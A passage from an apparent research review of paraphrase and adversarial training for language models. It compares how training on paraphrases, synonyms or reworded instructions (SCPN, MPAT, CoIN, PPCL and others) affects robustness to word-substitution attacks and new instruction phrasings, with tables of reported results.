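4. To use SCPN, a person supplies a sentence and a template with the top two levels of the desired structure. A second network fills in the rest of the structure before the first one writes the paraphrase.

SCPN turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". Raters judged 62% of a sample of its outputs to be grammatical paraphrases and 18% not to be paraphrases. Plain back-translation scored almost the same, but it mostly changed words, and 29% of its outputs kept the original template. If the coverage view is right, back-translation should therefore protect better against word swaps than SCPN does. On IMDB, Altinisik and colleagues found that back-translation beat most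 training on attacks, which is at least consistent with that.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MPAT*, test transfer from paraphrases to word swaps more directly. Their method combines paraphrases, WordNet synonyms and shifted word vectors, but they also trained networks on each component alone. The table shows success rates (%) for a word-substitution attack, apparently PWWS, and the transfer ratio from paraphrases to word swaps. ESIM is a network designed to compare two sentences.

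| Data | Network | Ordinary | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on synonyms | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 76.1 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 0.32 |
| IMDB | Two-way LSTM | 71.6 | 50.4 | 11.7 | 0.35 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 59.5 | 53.5 | 12.6 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | BERT | 44.6 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 0.17 |
| AG News | LSTM | 34.3 | 33.4 | 10.3 | 0.04 |
| AG News | Two-way LSTM | 35.6 | 32.2 | 10.2 | 0.13 |
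| AG News | Convolutional | 37.3 | 36.6 | 10.2 | 0.03 |
| AG News | BERT | 33.9 | 19.9 | 11.5 | 0.63 |
| SNLI | ESIM | 24.1 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 0.78 |
| SNLI | BERT | 29.2 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 0.93 |

Paraphrases gave almost as much protection as synonyms on SNLI but much less on IMDB. Overlap between the two kinds of rewording probably accounts for some of this difference. The paraphrasing program can rewrite a single phrase, such as changing "This movie" to "This film", which is effectively a synonym swap. Such a phrase is a large part of a short SNLI sentence, but changing it in a long review leaves nearly all the words the same. Differences between the datasets' texts don't explain everything, since the ratio on AG News was 0.63 for BERT and at most 0.13 for the other three networks.

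These ratios need careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues define success as the share of adversarial examples that a model gets wrong, which suggests that they reused a fixed set of examples and may have overstated the protection. PWWS and the synonym training also both take their synonyms from WordNet, so the direct protection in the denominator is about as strong as it could be.

They did not test the opposite direction, whether training on synonyms helps with paraphrases. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that training StarCoderBase on word changes made it worse at handling instructions with altered sentences.

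Training on poor paraphrases can also lower a model's accuracy on unaltered text. Iyyer and colleagues reported that SCPN's paraphrases made models more robust to changes of syntax without this harm. But when Kassem and Saad (2024) trained five newer models, including BERT and RoBERTa, in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, SCPN's paraphrases lowered accuracy on unaltered text in 19 of 23 comparisons. Some runs failed entirely, such as those in which RoBERTa-Large scored 49.91% on SST-2 both with SCPN and with paraphrases in other styles, as a model would if it gave every review the same label.

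Kassem and Saad instead trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning. For an original x with label y and a paraphrase x̂, the reward was

0.5 · (1 − p(y | x̂)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x̂)

Here p is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and MI (mutual implication) is the average of another model's scores for how strongly x implies x̂ and x̂ implies x. The first term rewards paraphrases that confuse the classifier, and the second penalises changes of meaning. Training on these paraphrases raised accuracy on unaltered text in 19 of the 23 comparisons. Training on better paraphrases can therefore avoid lowering that accuracy, but we can't tell from accuracy on unaltered text whether it also protects against word swaps.

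### New phrasings of an instruction

People who use instruction-following language models routinely word the same request in different ways. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, asked 36 graduate students to write instructions for tasks in two large benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-bench. They compared how well the models performed with the students' 319 instructions and with instructions seen in training. The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over four groups of tasks and for MMLU alone.

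| Model | All tasks, seen | All tasks, new | MMLU, seen | MMLU, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | 47.8 | 47.0 |

New phrasings lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points overall. The drop did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. The drop was much smaller on MMLU, where the students' instructions were closer to the familiar ones in the model's internal representations. That fits the coverage view, but across individual instructions the link between distance and accuracy was weak (p = 0.08).

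Another result looks more like reliance on a superficial feature of the wording. The larger Flan-T5 had higher average accuracy with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one. The wrong instructions still asked for the right form of answer, such as a choice between categories, and the model could often infer the task from the question. So the model may have used familiar wording mainly to recognise the required form of answer.

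Sun and colleagues then used GPT-4 to paraphrase some of the training instructions, and the results depended heavily on the training method. Retraining all of the smaller Flan-T5's parameters on the paraphrases cut its accuracy on new BIG-bench instructions from 51.9% to 42.3%. Freezing the model and training only a few extra vectors placed before the input left accuracy almost unchanged, at 52.1%. Adding a penalty for giving different output probabilities to two phrasings of the same instruction raised it to 53.7%. The same method raised Alpaca's accuracy from 42.9% to 46.6%. Adding more phrasings was therefore not enough, and retraining all the parameters on them lowered accuracy more than switching to the new instructions had.

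### Paraphrase training and other changes to instructions

A different penalty appeared to protect against several kinds of change at once. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained Alpaca on pairs of paraphrased instructions with a method called CoIN. It pulls together the model's representations of two phrasings with the same input and answer, and pushes apart those of one instruction with different inputs and answers. With s⁺ for the similarity of the matching pair and s⁻ for that of each mismatched pair, the added loss is

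−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) ÷ (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

The constant τ, set to 0.05, makes the loss highly sensitive to small differences in similarity. The table shows accuracy (%) on ten GLUE datasets with instructions new to the model.

| Change to the instruction | Ordinary training on the same data | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| Typos (DeepWordBug) | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 |
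| Word swaps (TextFooler) | 63.1 | 67.5 | 4.4 |
| Random string at the end | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

CoIN used only paraphrases in training but helped most with word swaps and least with paraphrases. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on some tasks with reward models. Paraphrases had lowered performance only a little before CoIN was applied, so there was less to regain. Both models in the table trained on the same data, so the gains measure the effect of the penalty, not of seeing paraphrases. The models had also trained on the GLUE tasks, which makes this an easier test than new phrasings of a new task.

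CoIN's advantage mostly disappeared in that harder test. In 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared it with other training methods on kinds of task that the models had not practised. CoIN had the highest average score on the larger Qwen3 but did no better than simple ways of mixing phrasings on the other three models. They traced the problem to where CoIN applies its penalty. It compares representations at the end of the answer, where it separated matching from mismatched pairs far better than any other method. At the end of the prompt, where the model starts to write its answer, CoIN lost most of that advantage on the Qwen models and all of it on the Llama models. The network had largely met the training objective without learning to represent reworded prompts similarly.

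A second method, PPCL, penalises differences between the output probabilities for two phrasings, much as Sun and colleagues' method did. The table shows how much those probabilities differed across phrasings at the end of the prompt, with 0 meaning no difference. Familiar tasks used the same phrasings as in training but different examples.

| Model | Familiar tasks, one phrasing | Familiar tasks, PPCL | New tasks, one phrasing | New tasks, PPCL |
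|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.109 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.145 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.114 | 0.021 | 0.085 | 0.062 |

PPCL made all four models much more consistent on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the two small models became less consistent than after training on a single phrasing, while the two large ones kept some of the improvement. This is one of the few signs that size helps robustness carry over, although Sadrieh and Štefánik also trained the large models differently. The penalty contributed little to the large models' improvement on new tasks, since mixing phrasings at random brought them to 0.070 and 0.068.

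The models were still considerably sensitive to wording after training on several phrasings. Averaged over the four models, the gap between the best and worst phrasing was between 40% and 47% of the average score, with or without a penalty, compared with 56% after training on one phrasing. The test phrasings included reordered answer options and requests as different as "Select the most plausible cause" and "Help me pick the more plausible option".

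*PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on prompts picked at random from a varied, generated set, and reports robustness to prompts outside the set. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) adapts embedding-space training to paraphrase. An inner loop learns a shift in the model's internal representations that acts like a difficult paraphrase, constrained to preserve the meaning, and an outer loop trains the model to cope with it. On the worst phrasing of each request, this raised the model's win rate in answer comparisons by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

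Training on one wording can also teach a skill that still works after modest rewording. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes 12 models fine-tuned to draw samples from a probability distribution given in the prompt. The tests rephrased the prompt as a question, put its numbers into a structured data format, or added a sentence about the weather. Every model had a smaller error with its worst wording after training than with its best wording before training. However, these changes kept most of the original prompt. One small model also still had an error of 1.10 with the structured format, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 with the other wordings.
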